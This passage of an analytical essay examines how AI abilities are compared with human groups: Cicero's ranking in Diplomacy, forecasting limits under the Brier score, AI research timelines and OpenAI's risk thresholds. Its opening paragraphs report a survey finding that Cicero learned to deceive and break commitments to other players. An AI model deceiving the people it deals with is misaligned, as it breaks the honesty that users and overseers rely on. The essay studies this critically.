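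When the survey came out, Park said in a press statement that Meta had succeeded in training Cicero to win but had failed to train it to win honestly. As evidence of its success, Park cited Cicero's place in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. The percentile makes the example more striking because it links deception with success against experienced players. It doesn't show that deception caused the success, which seems to have come more from Cicero's tactics than from its messages.

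Park and colleagues also called Cicero an expert liar. "Expert" implies a comparison with human liars. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' later games, Cicero was less persuasive than people and seemed to break its commitments less often. These results don't support the idea that Cicero was unusually deceptive, or good at deception, for a Diplomacy player.

The survey's main argument holds despite this objection. Park and colleagues wanted to show that an AI can learn to deceive even when its developers say they want honesty, and a few clear examples are enough for that. Their recommendation that regulators require strict risk assessments for AI systems capable of deception doesn't depend on whether Cicero ranked in the top 10% or the top half either.

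### Whether trained forecasters are near the limit

Other arguments depend on comparing AI with the strongest group of humans. In an essay quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

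Their reason is that part of the error in a forecast comes from chance, so no forecaster can remove it. The Brier score shows how this would work. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts q, their expected score is

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a true probability of 70%, it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A person who forecasts 60% has an expected score of 0.22. A perfect AI could improve on that score by only 0.01, or less than 5%.

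But the "true probability" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose the 70% figure averages two equally common situations, one in which the event has a 95% chance and one in which it has a 45% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart improves their expected score from 0.21 to about 0.15. If an AI could find such distinctions in records that people don't have time to read, it could beat a limit that had seemed fixed. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument therefore holds only if people are near the limit of what the available information allows, not just the limit of what they know.

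In summer 2026, bots nearly tied with Metaculus's Pros, who could use AI tools. That result is consistent with the prediction, though the contest was not limited to geopolitics. The prediction also doesn't specify how large a lead would count as "meaningfully" better, so the two sides could disagree about whether a small but reliable AI lead had refuted it.

For persuasion, the closest result is the experiment where Claude raised charity donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. The donors gave up money, but giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests. Testing the prediction would require studying decisions that people themselves later regarded as mistakes, which would be hard to do ethically.

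Astral Codex Ten treats forecasting as a test of whether there is something special about human ability. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, there may be. If it keeps improving, it could also surpass the best people at other skills. The first inference is weaker, since progress in forecasting could stop because the future is partly random. Programming contests have no equivalent limit, because every problem has a solution, and an OpenAI system has already won one against leading human finalists.

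An AI that only equals the best forecasters could still have large effects. According to Astral Codex Ten, asking a team of human superforecasters about a charity's chances takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars. FutureSearch's AI answered a similar question in five minutes for $8. At that price, people could request thousands of forecasts for the cost of one human project, including on questions nobody would have paid a team to study.

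### A forecast about the best researchers

Forecasts of AI progress also use elite comparison groups. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in November 2026, reports that all its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow its development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

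Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, not a test against the best researchers. The two measures are related, but a laboratory can speed up because AI does routine work quickly while people still choose the research questions. Estimating when AI will also make those choices requires judging how its present strengths will develop.

This forecast rightly compares AI with the best researchers, because the group wants to know when AI could continue research without any human specialist. The same comparison would be poorly suited to deciding when to begin taking precautions, since a system might speed up research considerably while still being worse than the best people at choosing projects. OpenAI's High threshold, which uses a mid-career assistant as its comparison, is meant to catch that earlier stage.

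### Whether the wording changes how people see the risk

A phrase such as "superhuman" or "top 10%" may also affect how dangerous readers think an AI is. OpenAI's bar exam percentile was widely repeated, which shows that such phrases spread but not that they change anyone's view of risk. The studies of Cicero, AlphaStar and the forecasting tournaments measured performance, not readers' reactions, so an effect on opinion has to be inferred.

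A survey experiment could test whether different accurate descriptions of the same result change people's views of AI risk. One group would read that Cicero ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than once, another that it came 10th among 83 participants, and a third that it averaged 25.8% of the points when an equal share was 14.3%. All three groups would then answer the same questions about the danger of such systems and the need for regulation. Any difference in their answers would come from the description, since the AI and its games would be the same.

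A word like "superhuman" could increase alarm, trust or neither. An Astral Codex Ten essay speculates that people may accept a precise probability more readily from an AI than from a human expert, partly because science fiction has taught them to expect it. But it suggests this probably wouldn't change much, because many people already ignore correct answers that an AI would give them for free.

### False alarms and late responses

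If the human comparison group is too weak, people may respond to abilities the AI doesn't have. A system that beats online workers may look ready to replace professionals, and one that beats an inexperienced game tester may look superhuman. Rules based on such results could delay useful products and divert money and attention from other dangers. Restrictions on AI for cybersecurity can also hold back defenders, who use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Repeated false alarms would probably make later warnings less convincing.

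A comparison group that is too strong can make people wait too long to adopt strict rules. In November 2026, a later version of Astra fell well short of the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Anyone using that standard to judge whether AI was powerful enough to need strict rules would have decided to wait, even though OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity more than two months earlier. An AI that is worse than every specialist can also cause harm if it is cheap and millions of people can use it.

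The acceptable balance depends on what each mistake would cost. In the simplest case, precautions are worth taking when

probability of danger × harm avoided > cost of precautions

If the harm would be 20 times as great as the burden of the precautions, the precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. OpenAI's policy follows similar reasoning. The company sometimes treats a threshold as reached when it can't rule this out, accepting some false alarms so that fewer responses come late. A scientist who wanted to call the same model superhuman would need much stronger evidence, because the main concern in science is usually to avoid false claims.

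A company can reduce both errors by using more than one comparison group. If a model does well against novices, the company could run a larger trial with trained people, which would do little harm if the first result was misleading. If the model matches experts, the company could impose a pause or a restriction on release. OpenAI's biological thresholds, one for novices and one for experts, already have part of this structure.
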